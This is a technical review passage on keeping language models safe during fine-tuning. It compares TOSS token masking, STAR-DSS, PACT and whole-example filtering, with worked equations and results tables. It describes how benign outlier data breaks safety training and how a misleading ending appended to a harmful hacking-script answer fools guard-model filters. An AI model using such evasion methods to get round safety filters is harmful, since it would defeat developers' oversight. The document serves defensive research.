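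Fine-tuning examples can damage a model's safety without resembling harmful text. In *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety*, a study of possible attacks, Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025) searched Alpaca and Dolly for statistical outliers without using harmful examples for comparison. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 of these outliers and rated the harmfulness of its answers to HEx-PHI requests from 1 to 5. The average was 3.47 for Alpaca outliers and 3.71 for Dolly outliers, compared with 1.13 and 1.21 for random examples.

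The first version of Guan and colleagues' search mostly found very short answers. According to them, these answers do damage because safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of a reply, and a very short answer trains the model on little else. LARF instead flagged long answers, many of them lists. Those it flagged for Llama 3.1 averaged about 350 tokens, compared with 138 for Alpaca as a whole. A length filter would therefore miss one kind or the other. Luxi He and colleagues also found the opening tokens especially informative, and computed their gradients from only the first ten tokens of each response.

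### Answers that are unsafe only in part

A simple way to filter openly harmful data is to run a guard model, which classifies text as safe or unsafe, and drop every example it flags. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* on entirely harmful data. The filter worked fairly well until they added a misleading ending to each answer. In one example, the answer is a hacking script followed by two sentences denying that it contains anything harmful. The guard model classifies the script alone as unsafe and the full answer as safe.

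Their alternative, STAR-DSS, runs the guard model on the unfinished answer every few tokens. The score V is the probability of "safe" when the guard model chooses between "safe" and "unsafe". For an answer that begins with a refusal, turns harmful and ends with another refusal, V rises, falls and rises again. The loss for each token is then

$$V\cdot\text{loss}+(1-V)\cdot\lambda\cdot\mathrm{KL}(\text{new}\,\|\,\text{original})$$

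KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution P is from another, Q, by averaging ln(P/Q) over outcomes drawn from P. It is zero when they are identical. When the answer looks safe, the model learns from it as usual. When it looks unsafe, the second term keeps the new model's predictions close to the original model's, and the constant λ sets how strongly.

The table shows the share of AdvBench requests that Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct answered safely, according to GPT-4o, before and after fine-tuning on harmful data.

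| Treatment of the harmful data | Harmful examples the guard missed | Safe answers |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | – | 90.2% |
| No filter | – | 3.3% |
| Filter with Granite Guardian | 3% | 79.2% |
| Filter with Llama Guard | 18% | 56.4% |
| Filter with Granite Guardian, misleading ending | 34% | 14.8% |
| STAR-DSS | – | 89.4% |
| STAR-DSS, misleading ending | – | 82.9% |

(The last row uses a larger λ than the row above it.)

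The misleading ending defeats the filter but does STAR-DSS little harm. These answers were harmful throughout apart from their endings, so dropping them entirely would have been right. A whole-example filter could do this by using the same partial scores and dropping any answer that looks unsafe at some point. The experiment therefore supports checking unfinished answers more strongly than it supports training on parts of them. Unlike the filter, STAR-DSS also pulls the model toward the original, which could explain some of its advantage.

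Scoring partial answers does not solve the problem of harmless-looking data either. On the GSM8K word problems, the guard model's score stayed near 1 throughout, so the second term almost vanishes and STAR-DSS becomes standard fine-tuning.

### Filtering tokens and documents in pretraining

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, compared large and small units more directly, but in pretraining, the stage at which a model learns most of its knowledge. They tried to keep models from learning medicine while preserving related knowledge such as biology. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous subjects because models of the size they could train would hardly learn those subjects.

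They trained one classifier to label documents and another to label tokens. For models with 521 million parameters, they varied the share of tokens filtered from 3 to 50 percent. When both methods gave the same loss on medical text, token filtering gave a lower loss on biology, so it removed the unwanted knowledge with less damage to other knowledge.

At 1.8 billion parameters, a model trained with token filtering predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. For document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. The models trained on filtered data scored around chance on two medical exams but did not do noticeably worse on other subjects.

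The 7,000-fold figure comes from replacing each medical token with a placeholder. Loss masking, which TOSS uses, leaves the tokens visible as context, and Rathi and Radford point out that a model may still learn something about them that way. Their task also differs from preserving refusals, because a classifier can learn to recognize medical vocabulary, while the tokens that weaken safety training may be ordinary words.

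### The vocabulary of refusal

Ordinary words also matter for refusing. In *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) compared the safety-trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with its base model, Qwen2.5-7B. They had the safety-trained model answer harmful questions, then ran both models on those answers. At every position, they subtracted the base model's probability for each token in the vocabulary from the safety-trained model's. They called the 50 tokens with the largest average difference "safety tokens". The top ten include "I", "cannot" and "assistant", but also "or" and a comma.

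To test whether these tokens affect safety, the researchers changed the tokens' raw scores while the base model was writing. Without intervention, the model's attack success rate was 33.5 percent. Adding 5 to the scores of the safety tokens, which multiplies each one's odds against an unboosted token by about 148, reduced the rate to 0.5 percent. Blocking the tokens raised it to 41.5 percent. The same interventions on random tokens gave 35.0 and 34.0 percent.

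Boosting had a large effect, but the comparison with random tokens would be weaker than it looks if most of those tokens were rare words, since boosting them would have changed little. Blocking had a much smaller effect, so the base model could still use other words to refuse many requests.

PACT trains on all the data but adds a KL penalty that keeps the model's relative probabilities for the safety tokens close to the original model's. It gives more weight to tokens with larger average differences. When the training answer is harmful, the original model's predictions also depend on the harmful text so far, which may make it less likely to refuse. PACT therefore mixes in predictions that the original model makes from the answer alone, without the user's request.

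With up to 10 percent harmful data, PACT had attack success rates of 13.5 to 29.5 percent on HarmBench and task accuracy close to that of ordinary fine-tuning. This supports protecting a small set of tokens, but not necessarily removing tokens from the data. PACT protects the vocabulary entry "I" wherever it occurs, while TOSS scores each occurrence in context, so it can mask "I" in one answer and keep it in another.

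### Advantages of filtering whole examples

Whole-example filters are simpler than token masks, and their selections can be used with any model. Shen and colleagues trained SEAL's ranker on Pythia-2.8B or Phi-3-mini, then used the selected data to fine-tune Merlinite-7B, a model from another family. With 80 percent of the data kept, the average safety win rate rose by 15.7 or 19.1 points, depending on the ranker, compared with 5.0 for random selection. A token mask fits only text that has been split in the same way, and Li and colleagues transferred TOSS masks only between models that share a tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens.

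Filtering can also take little compute. LARF scored Alpaca in half an hour on one GPU, while SEAL took six hours on eight. And a person can read a discarded example and judge whether it was worth keeping, which is harder to do with a few masked words scattered through an answer.

When nobody is trying to deceive the guard model, plain filtering does almost as well as STAR-DSS. Peng and colleagues mixed nine parts GSM8K problems with one part harmful examples and one part trusted safe answers. The model trained on filtered data answered 94.2 percent of AdvBench requests safely and solved 35.6 percent of GSM8K problems, while the STAR-DSS model scored 97.5 and 35.1 percent. The SEAL model scored only 15.8 percent on AdvBench, but it did not train on the safe answers as the other two did.

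A good guard model may be enough for a dataset with some openly harmful examples. The argument for scoring tokens rather than whole examples is strongest when the same answer contains both useful and damaging signals. Li and colleagues found that the same loss-gap score worked better on tokens than on whole examples, but their argument for tokens began with a diagnosis of fine-tuned models.

### The TOSS diagnosis

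Li and colleagues wanted to know at which positions in an answer fine-tuning moves a model away from its original safe behaviour. For each token in the custom dataset, they compared three next-token distributions: P_c from the fine-tuned model, P_s from the original safe model and P_h from a safety-degraded model. Their measure is the difference of two KL divergences:

$$\Delta\mathrm{KL}=\mathrm{KL}(P_c\,\|\,P_s)-\mathrm{KL}(P_c\,\|\,P_h)$$

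A positive ΔKL means that the fine-tuned model is closer to the safety-degraded model than to the original. Suppose a reply can begin only with "I" (as in "I cannot") or "Sure". The original model gives "I" a probability of 0.9, the safety-degraded model 0.1 and the fine-tuned model 0.4. The fine-tuned model's divergence is 0.75 from the original and 0.31 from the safety-degraded model, so ΔKL is 0.44.

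Writing out both divergences shows what the measure has in common with the loss gap. The terms that involve only P_c cancel, leaving

$$\Delta\mathrm{KL}=\sum_v P_c(v)\left[\ln P_h(v)-\ln P_s(v)\right]$$

The bracket is the token's loss under the original model minus its loss under the safety-degraded model. ΔKL is the average of this gap over all the tokens the fine-tuned model might write next. The TOSS score replaces the original model with the utility model and uses only the token that appears in the data.

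The values were largest in the first few tokens of the response, where the fine-tuned model tended to begin a compliant answer instead of a refusal. Values also peaked later, including at the seventh token. The tokens with high values ranged from openly suspicious words such as "crime" to words with no apparent connection to harm.

Some of the early peak follows from the choice of comparison models. ΔKL can be large only where the predictions of the original and safety-degraded models differ, and on harmful requests they differ most obviously at the start of the response, where one model refuses and the other complies. The measure shows how the model has changed but doesn't identify which training tokens caused the change.

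Li and colleagues came closer to testing the cause by excluding the first five tokens of every response from the training loss and comparing the result with standard fine-tuning. Safety improved on HEx-PHI, which suggests that training on the opening tokens contributes to the damage, but the model's answers got worse on SlimOrca, which tests ordinary usefulness. It is also unclear how much of the safety gain came from the position of the tokens and how much from training on fewer of them, because there was no comparison that masked equally many random tokens.

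Their examples show why masking the first five tokens reduces usefulness. In a multiple-choice question, the response begins with the letter of the correct option, so masking removes the answer from training and keeps only the text that follows. When the task is to delete the spaces from a sentence, the first tokens contain part of the solution.

Peng and colleagues found that this problem was worse with Deep Token, an earlier method that keeps the model's predictions for the first five response tokens close to the original model's. After training on their mixture of mathematics, harmful examples and safe answers, the model solved only 8.0 percent of GSM8K problems with Deep Token, compared with 35.6 percent with plain filtering. Protecting fixed positions also does nothing about harmful text that starts later, and Deep Token's defence failed when Peng and colleagues put a harmless opening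 before each harmful answer.

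## March 2026: the loss-gap score and what it assumes

Masking the first five tokens of every answer made fine-tuning safer, but it also hid text that the model needed to learn. Li and colleagues therefore score each token separately and mask only those with the highest scores. They presented TOSS at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference. The method has five steps:

1. Make two copies of the safety-trained base model. Fine-tune one on harmful instructions with harmful answers to get the safety-degraded model. Fine-tune the other on good examples of the intended task to get the utility model.
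2. Run the custom dataset through both models and record the loss of every response token under each.
3. Subtract each token's loss under the safety-degraded model from its loss under the utility model.
4. Rank the response tokens of the whole dataset by this difference and mask the top share, d.
5. Fine-tune the original base model on the custom dataset, leaving the masked tokens out of the training loss.

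In the main experiments d was 0.1, so training left out one response token in ten. The reference models only score data, so a developer can delete them once the mask exists. TOSS computes each score once, before training starts. A developer can therefore inspect the mask in advance, but unlike Rho-1's selection, the mask doesn't adapt as the model learns.

### The score and the mask

Let P_h be the probability that the safety-degraded model gives to a response token, and P_u the probability that the utility model gives it. Both models see the instruction and all the earlier response tokens. The score is

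$$S=(-\ln P_u)-(-\ln P_h)=\ln\frac{P_h}{P_u}$$

A score of zero means that the two models find the token equally probable, and each doubling of the ratio adds 0.69. Here are four tokens from different answers, with invented probabilities:

| Token | Context | P_h | P_u | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the" | Any answer | 0.60 | 0.62 | −0.03 |
| "Sure" | First word of a reply | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.47 |
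| "lock" | Instructions for a break-in | 0.20 | 0.02 | 2.30 |
| "42" | Solution to a mathematics problem | 0.05 | 0.50 | −2.30 |

If these four tokens were the whole dataset and d were 0.25, TOSS would mask "lock" and train on the rest. At d = 0.5 it would also mask "Sure". At d = 0.75 it would mask "the" as well, although the utility model predicts that token slightly better than the safety-degraded model. TOSS chooses tokens only by the rank of their scores, so the cutoff can fall above or below zero.

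The moderate score for "Sure" is realistic. *GradShield* (2026), another method for preserving safety during fine-tuning, uses "Sure" at the start of a reply as a marker of compliance and "I" as a marker of refusal. But chat models also begin many harmless answers with "Sure", so a utility model will often give it a fair probability. The masked tokens that Li and colleagues show include "breaking" and "safe", from an answer about opening a boss's safe, as well as ordinary words that have no visible connection to harm.

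The mask m is 0 for a token in the top share d and 1 for every other token. In the notation used earlier for standard fine-tuning, the training loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\frac{1}{\sum_i n_i}\sum_i\sum_{j=1}^{n_i}-m_{i,j}\ln P(y_{i,j}\mid x_i,\,y_{i,1},\dots,y_{i,j-1};\,\theta)$$

Masked tokens stay in the context, and the summed loss is still divided by a token count that includes them, so each kept token has the same weight as in standard fine-tuning.

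*TAME* (Masud and Parvez, 2026) masks tokens to prevent emergent misalignment, which is broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad answers. Unlike TOSS, it divides by the number of kept tokens only. Because it masks 40 percent of tokens, this raises the weight of each kept token by 67 percent. The same change to TOSS at d = 0.1 would raise it by only 11 percent. The effect would probably be even smaller in practice, because Adam, the optimiser used in most fine-tuning, scales its updates by the recent size of the gradients, which largely cancels a constant factor.

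TOSS ranks the tokens from the whole dataset together, as one variant of *Token Cleaning* does. Li and colleagues found that harmful examples lost a much larger share of their tokens than ordinary examples, many of which lost almost none. If TOSS instead masked the same share of every answer, it would leave unsafe tokens in the harmful answers and remove useful tokens from the rest.

### Splitting the score with the base model

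Li and colleagues explain the score by comparing both reference models with the base model they started from. If P_0 is the token's probability under the base model, then

$$S=\underbrace{\ln\frac{P_0}{P_u}}_{\text{utility part}}+\underbrace{\ln\frac{P_h}{P_0}}_{\text{safety part}}$$

The utility part is positive when training on good task data made the token less probable, and the safety part is positive when training on harmful data made it more probable. If the base model gives "lock" a probability of 0.04 and utility training halves that to 0.02, the utility part is 0.69. If harmful training raises the base model's probability fivefold to 0.20, the safety part is 1.61. The total is 2.30, as before.

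The split shows why TOSS uses two reference models. Suppose both sets of reference data contain many numbered instructions, and both kinds of training raise the probability of "Step" from 0.05 to 0.20. The safety part alone, 1.39, would make the token look suspicious, but the utility part is −1.39, so the score is zero and TOSS most likely keeps the token.

P_0 cancels when the two parts are added, so TOSS never has to run the base model on the custom dataset. This saves some computation but discards information. If the base model had given "lock" a probability of 0.20 instead of 0.04, harmful training would have left that probability unchanged. The safety part would be zero, and the whole 2.30 would come from the utility part. TOSS would still mask the token, although the score would show only that utility training made the word less likely. That might reflect a difference in style or subject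 and have nothing to do with safety.

### Why a high score might identify a damaging token

The score describes how two finished models differ in predicting a token, but a developer wants to know how training on that token would change a third model. Li and colleagues give only an intuitive argument for connecting the score to this effect. A short calculation, which is not in their paper, supports the connection more strongly.

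Let g be the gradient of the token's loss under the base model, and let δ_u and δ_h be the changes to the weights that produced the utility model and the safety-degraded model. If both changes are small, the token's loss changes in proportion to them:

$$\text{loss}_u\approx\text{loss}_0+g\cdot\delta_u,\qquad \text{loss}_h\approx\text{loss}_0+g\cdot\delta_h$$

Subtracting gives

$$S\approx g\cdot(\delta_u-\delta_h)$$

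One step of plain gradient descent on this token, with learning rate η, changes the weights by −ηg. The score can therefore be rewritten as

$$S\approx\frac{1}{\eta}\,(-\eta g)\cdot(\delta_h-\delta_u)$$

The vector δ_h − δ_u points from the utility model to the safety-degraded model, so a high score means a training step on the token moves the model in that direction, as harmful data would but good task data would not.

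The same approximation connects TOSS with the earlier filters for whole examples. If plain gradient descent produced the reference models, then δ_h is roughly a negative multiple of the average gradient on the harmful data, G_h, and δ_u is a negative multiple of the average gradient on the utility data, G_u. This gives

$$S\approx c_h\,g\cdot G_h-c_u\,g\cdot G_u$$

where c_h and c_u grow with the learning rate and the number of steps used for each model. He, Xia and Henderson ranked whole examples with a score of this form, using refusals where TOSS uses good task data. The two terms need not have equal weight. Li and colleagues used a learning rate ten times higher for the safety-degraded model, so harmful data probably had more influence on their scores than utility data did.

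TOSS gets this estimate without computing a gradient for each token. Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *LESS*, used gradients to choose whole fine-tuning examples that would help with a given task. They noted that choosing individual tokens might work better but thought it would take far too much computation, since every token needs its own gradient. TOSS needs only one forward pass through each of its two reference models to get the token probabilities.

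### Evidence for the approximation

The calculation relies on a symmetry. TOSS trains on harmful data, measures how the loss on a token changes, and uses the result to estimate how training on that token would change the loss on harmful data. Ko, Kang and colleagues (2024) tested this kind of symmetry on image classifiers in *The Mirrored Influence Hypothesis*. They removed training images and measured the change in loss on test images. Then they added the test images to the training data and measured the change in loss on the original training images.

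The correlation between the two effects was at least 0.97 on all three image datasets for a simple linear classifier, and between 0.86 and 0.98 for small neural networks. For the neural networks, Ko and colleagues had to measure groups of images because random differences between training runs can hide the effect of a single image. They also mislabeled half of the training images to make the effects larger. TOSS ranks single tokens, and the effect of training on one token is presumably even harder to distinguish from noise.

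Masud and Parvez provide a more direct check on a language model. They scored 409,330 response tokens of bad medical advice, using a version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that other researchers had fine-tuned on that advice. Each token's score is its ln P under the fine-tuned model minus its ln P under the original, the same form as the safety part of the TOSS score. To estimate what the gradient alone would predict, they reduced the change in weights to a quarter of its size and recalculated the scores. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.81.

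The linear approximation therefore preserved much of the order in that model. The true agreement could be lower, because a quarter of the full change is not a very small step and because both sets of scores use the same starting probabilities.

### When the approximation fails

Large changes to the weights break the proportionality. Suppose the base model gives a token a probability of 0.04, and harmful training raises the token's raw score by 4 relative to every other token. The probability rises to 0.69, so ln P increases by 2.85. The linear estimate predicts an increase of 3.84, which would require a probability of 1.86. This is a serious concern for TOSS because the safety-degraded model's weights must differ enough from the base model's for it to comply with requests that the base model refuses.

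In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) derived limits on this error that depend on how smoothly the model's outputs change with its weights and on how strongly a penalty holds those weights near their original values. In a test with RoBERTa, a small language model, removing a strong penalty let the weights move 3.4 times as far on a grammar-judgment task, and the distance between the model's actual outputs and the linear prediction rose from 1.06 to 1.47. On a sentiment task, that distance rose from 1.71 to 2.79, but it was largest with a very weak penalty.

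Another difficulty is that the gradients change over the many steps of fine-tuning. A step that would have made the base model less safe may have a different effect on a model halfway through training.

Adam breaks the symmetry even when the steps are small. Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, showed that early in fine-tuning Adam uses approximately the sign of each gradient entry and ignores its size. For example, in a model with two weights, a harmful example might have the gradient (1, 2) and a token the gradient (3, −1). Their dot product is 1, so under plain gradient descent with learning rate η, training on either one lowers the loss on the other by η.

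With sign updates, a step on the harmful example changes the weights by −η(1, 1) and lowers the token's loss by 2η. A step on the token changes the weights by −η(1, −1) and raises the harmful example's loss by η. The safety part of the token's score would be positive even though training on the token would make the harmful answer less probable.

The formula S ≈ g·(δ_u − δ_h) still holds under Adam, because it doesn't depend on how training produced the two changes. But training on the token no longer moves the weights by −ηg. Xia and colleagues handled this in *LESS* by replacing each training example's gradient with the update Adam would make for it. TOSS has no such correction. The problem may be worse later in training, since research that Malladi and colleagues cite found that no fixed formula of this kind can describe Adam in general when batches are large.

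Still, the linear view is often reasonable. Malladi and colleagues found that fine-tuning often behaved almost linearly across 14 language tasks when they phrased the task as filling in a missing word in a natural sentence. But their models were older and much smaller than today's chat models, and the tasks involved classification rather than open-ended answers.

### An argument that doesn't need small steps

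The TOSS rule also follows from Bayes' rule, with different approximations. Brandfonbrener, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CoLoR-Filter*, used Bayes' rule to choose pretraining text that makes a target collection as probable as possible. It takes little work to adapt their derivation to safety. Let K be the tokens that a developer keeps, D_u the utility data and D_h the harmful data. A model that learns from K should give D_u a high probability and D_h a low one, so the aim is to maximize ln P(D_u | K) − ln P(D_h | K). Applying Bayes' rule to both terms gives

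$$\ln P(D_u\mid K)-\ln P(D_h\mid K)=\ln P(K\mid D_u)-\ln P(K\mid D_h)+\text{constant}$$

P(K) appears in both terms and cancels, just as the base model cancels in the TOSS score. If we replace P(K | D_u) with the probability that the utility model gives to the kept tokens, and P(K | D_h) with the probability that the safety-degraded model gives them, the right-hand side becomes the negative of the kept tokens' total score, plus the constant. When the number of kept tokens is fixed, the best choice is to drop the tokens with the highest scores, which is what TOSS does.

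This argument assumes that fine-tuning is ideal Bayesian learning, which it isn't. It also uses one model to represent all the models that a set of data would support, which Brandfonbrener and colleagues call their main simplifying assumption. Their method nevertheless worked well in pretraining. They used two models with 150 million parameters to select text for a model with 1.2 billion, which then performed as well on books as a model trained on 25 times as much randomly chosen text.

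The two arguments rely on different approximations, so one may still hold if the other fails. Both take the reference data as given. They support masking tokens that would make D_h more probable relative to D_u, but they do not establish whether D_h is a good proxy for the behaviour a developer wants to prevent.

### What else has to be true

*Token Cleaning* explains that a loss difference between two models shows which model is better if one trusts the token, or whether the token is good if one trusts the models. TOSS uses the difference to judge tokens, so its scores depend on the models being reliable. A high score could come from a damaging token or from a badly trained reference model, and the score alone doesn't show which. Interpreting the score as risk requires five assumptions.

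**The score assumes that the harmful data represent the harms that matter.** Suppose the harmful examples concern violence and drugs, and the custom dataset contains persuasive scripts for investment fraud. Harmful training may still raise the probability of "Sure", because compliance looks similar across subjects. It is less likely to raise the probability of fraud-specific words, so the safety part of their score will be near zero and TOSS will probably keep them. Li and colleagues tested a similar case by leaving privacy violations out of the harmful reference data and adding them to the custom dataset. The resulting model was still safer than one with standard fine-tuning.

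Harm that comes from how an answer is worded may be harder for the reference model to cover. In the Llama model trained on bad medical advice, Masud and Parvez found that high-scoring tokens were often words that expressed unwarranted certainty, such as "completely", "perfectly" and "safe". These words made up 5.3 percent of the response tokens but 12.9 percent of the total score within the top one percent. Medical vocabulary made up 2.9 percent of the tokens and 0.44 percent of that score. The pattern was less clear in a Qwen model, where the rarity of the words explained most of it. A reference model trained on instructions for crimes might not assign "completely" a higher probability.

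**The score assumes that the reference models differ only in safety and task skill.** Any other difference between their training sets also affects it. If the harmful answers are chatty and the utility answers are formal, a contraction such as "it's" will score high throughout the custom dataset. TOSS will then mask some informal tokens instead of unsafe ones, leaving more unsafe tokens in training and making the final model more formal than the developer intended. Starting both models from the same base helps because tendencies they share cancel in the subtraction, but it can't remove differences that come from the new data.

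The utility data must also cover the intended task. If they contained no mathematics, the utility model might give "42" a probability of 0.05 instead of 0.50. The token's score would rise from −2.30 to 0, and TOSS would be more likely to mask a correct answer. Utility data can themselves weaken safety training, as Dolly and Alpaca did. A utility model that has begun to comply with harmful requests will give harmful answers a higher probability, which narrows the gap that TOSS depends on.

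**The score assumes that a token's likelihood tracks its effect in training.** A lesson on fraud might quote a phishing email to warn against it, and the quoted words could have a high probability under the safety-degraded model even if the lesson does no damage. The score could also miss harmful tokens. *GradShield* reports that fine-tuning on harmful answers that begin with "I can help" instead of "Sure" still makes "Sure" more probable. The "I" in these answers may score low because a reply that starts with "I" is usually a refusal. Whether TOSS catches such an answer depends on the scores of the words that follow.

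Masud and Parvez say their scores do not measure what would happen if a token were left out, so they tested the effect of leaving tokens out by training new models. A small Llama model fine-tuned on all the bad advice gave misaligned answers to 8.6 percent of unrelated questions. Masking the 40 percent of tokens with the highest scores reduced this to 0.4 percent, while masking the same number of random tokens left it at 8.0 percent. The corresponding rates for a small Qwen model were 4.5, 0.1 and 6.4 percent.

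This is good evidence that scores of this form can find tokens that matter. However, Masud and Parvez trained only one model for each condition, and the model that supplied their scores was trained on the same collection of bad advice. TOSS uses separate harmful data, which will usually match the scored data less closely. High scores also went mostly to tokens that had low probability under the original model (a correlation of 0.68). The targeted mask therefore removed more of the training loss than the random one, which may explain some of its advantage.

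**Tokens can be judged one at a time.** Token scores add up over an answer, so 200 tokens that each score 0.1 make the whole answer almost 500 million times more probable under the safety-degraded model than under the utility model. Yet TOSS might mask none of them, because "lock" and similar words elsewhere score far higher. TOSS could therefore leave many weak signals in a dataset that together do more damage than the few strong ones it removes.

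A related problem is that once an answer has begun to describe a break-in, the utility model also assigns a higher probability, P_u, to the later tokens that continue the description. Their scores may therefore fall even as the text becomes more detailed. TOSS could then mask the opening and train on much of what follows, with the masked opening still visible as context. Axelrod's objection about repetition also applies, because removing every example of a useful but high-scoring phrase counts as no worse than removing the same number of unrelated words.

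**TOSS assumes that the discard ratio, d, matches the share of unsafe tokens.** It always masks the same share, even if the dataset contains no unsafe tokens. If 30,000 of a dataset's one million response tokens are unsafe, a perfect ranking with d = 0.1 masks all 30,000 and another 70,000 that are harmless. If 200,000 are unsafe, the same setting leaves half of them in training. *Token Cleaning* found no workable way to estimate the share of bad tokens and also uses a fixed ratio.

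The mathematics in *Token Cleaning* gives a rough estimate of how accurate a mask must be. The paper treats each token as having a correct label, keep or mask, and derives an upper limit on a trained model's error. The limit rises with the share of wrong labels and falls with the number of tokens kept. With a million tokens and d = 0.1, masking lowers the limit if it reduces the share of wrong labels by about 0.02 percentage points. Masking an unsafe token corrects a label, while masking a useful one creates an error, so masking lowers the limit only if slightly more than half of the masked tokens are unsafe. In the dataset with 30,000 unsafe tokens, even a perfect ranking would not lower the limit, because only 30 percent of the masked tokens would be unsafe.

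The limit applies to an idealized form of training and counts both kinds of mistake equally. A developer who would give up ten useful tokens to remove one damaging token could reasonably choose a much larger d.

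## How the safety-degraded model is built and refined

Li and colleagues made both reference models from the safety-trained chat model they wanted to customize, either Llama-3-8B-Instruct or Llama-2-7B-Chat. For the safety-degraded model, they sampled about 10 percent of Anthropic's public red-teaming set, which records people trying to get harmful answers out of AI models. They limited the sample to certain kinds of harm, such as crime, violence, abuse and offensive queries. For the utility model, they sampled about 3 percent of OpenOrca, a public collection of millions of general instructions with answers by OpenAI's models. Both samples closely resemble the custom dataset, whose harmful and ordinary examples came from the same two sources.

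Both models were trained with small LoRA adapters on the same attention layers, for two passes through their data in batches of 64. Only the learning rate differed, at 0.0001 for the safety-degraded model and 0.00001 for the utility model.

### What the unequal learning rates do to the score

The size of each weight update is proportional to the learning rate, so one update moves the safety-degraded model about ten times as far as the utility model. A plausible reason for the larger updates is that safety training has made harmful answers improbable, so the model has to change a lot before it predicts them well, whereas a chat model already predicts ordinary good answers.

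The side effect is that the two models no longer cancel each other's shared tendencies. As long as the weight changes are small, a token's score is the rise in its log-probability from harmful training minus the rise from utility training, and a higher learning rate multiplies its own term. Here are two tokens with invented values:

| Token | Rise from harmful training | Rise from utility training | Score at equal rates | Score with the harmful rate ten times higher |
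|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Step" | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 1.80 |
| "lock" | 0.15 | −0.05 | 0.20 | 1.55 |

At equal rates, only "lock" looks risky. With the tenfold rate, "Step" ranks above "lock", although both datasets favor "Step" equally. If the harmful term grew large enough, the score would effectively depend on the safety-degraded model alone. Li and colleagues tested scoring with that model alone, which improved safety but made the fine-tuned model much less useful.

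The utility model used a lower learning rate but probably took many more updates. The main safety-degraded Llama-2 model probably trained on 1,300 harmful examples, since a model trained on that many gave matching win rates in a separate test. Two passes through 1,300 examples make about 41 updates, which at the higher rate can move the weights as far as 410 updates at the lower one. The utility model trained on 3% of OpenOrca, which is 30,000 examples, or more than 900 updates, even if the dataset has only one million entries. Its weights may therefore have moved further in total. This measure is crude because updates in different directions partly undo each other, and we can't tell from the settings alone which dataset had more influence on the published scores.

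### How much harmful data the score needs

Li and colleagues trained three safety-degraded versions of Llama-2-7B-Chat, on 1,300, 1,000 and 500 harmful examples, and used each to select tokens. The table gives win rates against standard fine-tuning. The last two columns show results after two rounds of TOSS-Pro, which refines the safety-degraded model.

| Harmful examples | HEx-PHI (safety), TOSS | SlimOrca (usefulness), TOSS | HEx-PHI, TOSS-Pro | SlimOrca, TOSS-Pro |
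|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,300 | 69 | 57.29 | 74.43 | 60.73 |
| 1,000 | 55.96 | 53.47 | 74.11 | 56.80 |
| 500 | 43.81 | 50.12 | 73.87 | 59.45 |

With the weakest reference model, TOSS produced a less safe model than training on the whole dataset without filtering. It also did worse than masking random tokens, which needs no reference models and scored 49.16 on HEx-PHI. The evidence that TOSS did harm is modest, because with 330 prompts the win rate has a standard error of up to 2.8 points, and 43.81 is only a little more than two standard errors below 50. The 13-point drop between 1,300 and 1,000 examples is much clearer. It is also more worrying for anyone who wants to use plain TOSS, because a set of 1,000 harmful examples doesn't look obviously inadequate.

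A barely trained safety-degraded model still predicts text much as the original chat model does, so the safety part of the score is close to zero and the ranking depends mostly on which tokens utility training made less probable. That would explain why safety fails to improve, since Li and colleagues also saw no safety gain when they scored tokens with the utility model alone. Separately, safety might fall if the custom dataset contains some refusals and the mask happens to cover them, because training would lose examples that would have supported safety.

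The test also changes both the variety of the data and the amount of training. If the other settings stayed the same, 500 examples gave about 16 updates instead of 41, so either change could explain why that model was the weakest. Compliance is a poor measure of whether a reference model is ready, because the score depends on how well the model predicts the words of harmful answers. A model can start complying after very little training, as Qi and colleagues found with ten examples, and still predict those words badly.

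### Refining the model with TOSS-Pro

TOSS-Pro looks for more harmful training data in the custom dataset itself:

1. Train the two reference models as in TOSS.
2. Score every response token in the custom dataset.
3. Go down the ranking from the highest-scoring token and collect the example that contains each token, skipping any example already collected in this round, until there are k examples.
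4. Add these examples to the harmful set and train the safety-degraded model further on the enlarged set.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4. The experiments used two rounds.
6. Score the dataset once more with the final safety-degraded model and the unchanged utility model, then mask tokens and fine-tune as in TOSS.

The collected examples also stay in the custom dataset, so the safety-degraded model later scores text it has trained on. Its loss falls on every token of a collected example, including tokens that played no part in the selection, so all of their scores rise. TOSS-Pro therefore moves partway back toward filtering whole examples. Similar text elsewhere in the dataset will also score higher, as intended.

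The three Llama-2 starting models ended within 0.6 points of each other on safety and within about four points on usefulness. Li and colleagues conclude that their approach does not need a good initial reference model.

That conclusion probably holds only for datasets like theirs. When they refined the utility model in a separate experiment, they collected 5,000 examples per round. If they used a similar k for the harmful set, the new examples would far outnumber even the 1,300 initial ones, which could explain why the starting data stopped mattering. But about one in five examples in their custom dataset was harmful, so there were plenty to collect. In a dataset with few or no harmful examples, a weak starting model would have little or nothing suitable to learn from.

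Li and colleagues also compared plain TOSS with several versions of the refinement on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They added a second safety test, drawn from Anthropic's data on helpful and harmless answers.

| Method | Anthropic test (safety) | HEx-PHI (safety) | SlimOrca (usefulness) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOSS | 88.82 | 87.54 | 68.37 |
| TOSS-Pro, one round | 88.54 | 91.13 | 67.66 |
| TOSS-Pro, two rounds | 88.85 | 93.79 | 68.85 |
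| TOSS-Pro with randomly selected examples | 87.78 | 87.37 | 63.12 |
| Utility model refined instead, two rounds | 87.18 | 84.63 | 67.42 |

The first round added 3.6 points on HEx-PHI and the second added 2.7. Neither gain is large compared with the chance variation in 330 prompts, though the combined gain of 6.3 points is less likely to be due to chance. This model did not improve on the Anthropic test, perhaps because the initial harmful data already resembled that test. Llama-2 did improve on it, from 83.22 to 86.98.

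The random control shows that extra training on just any examples does not help. The metric matters.

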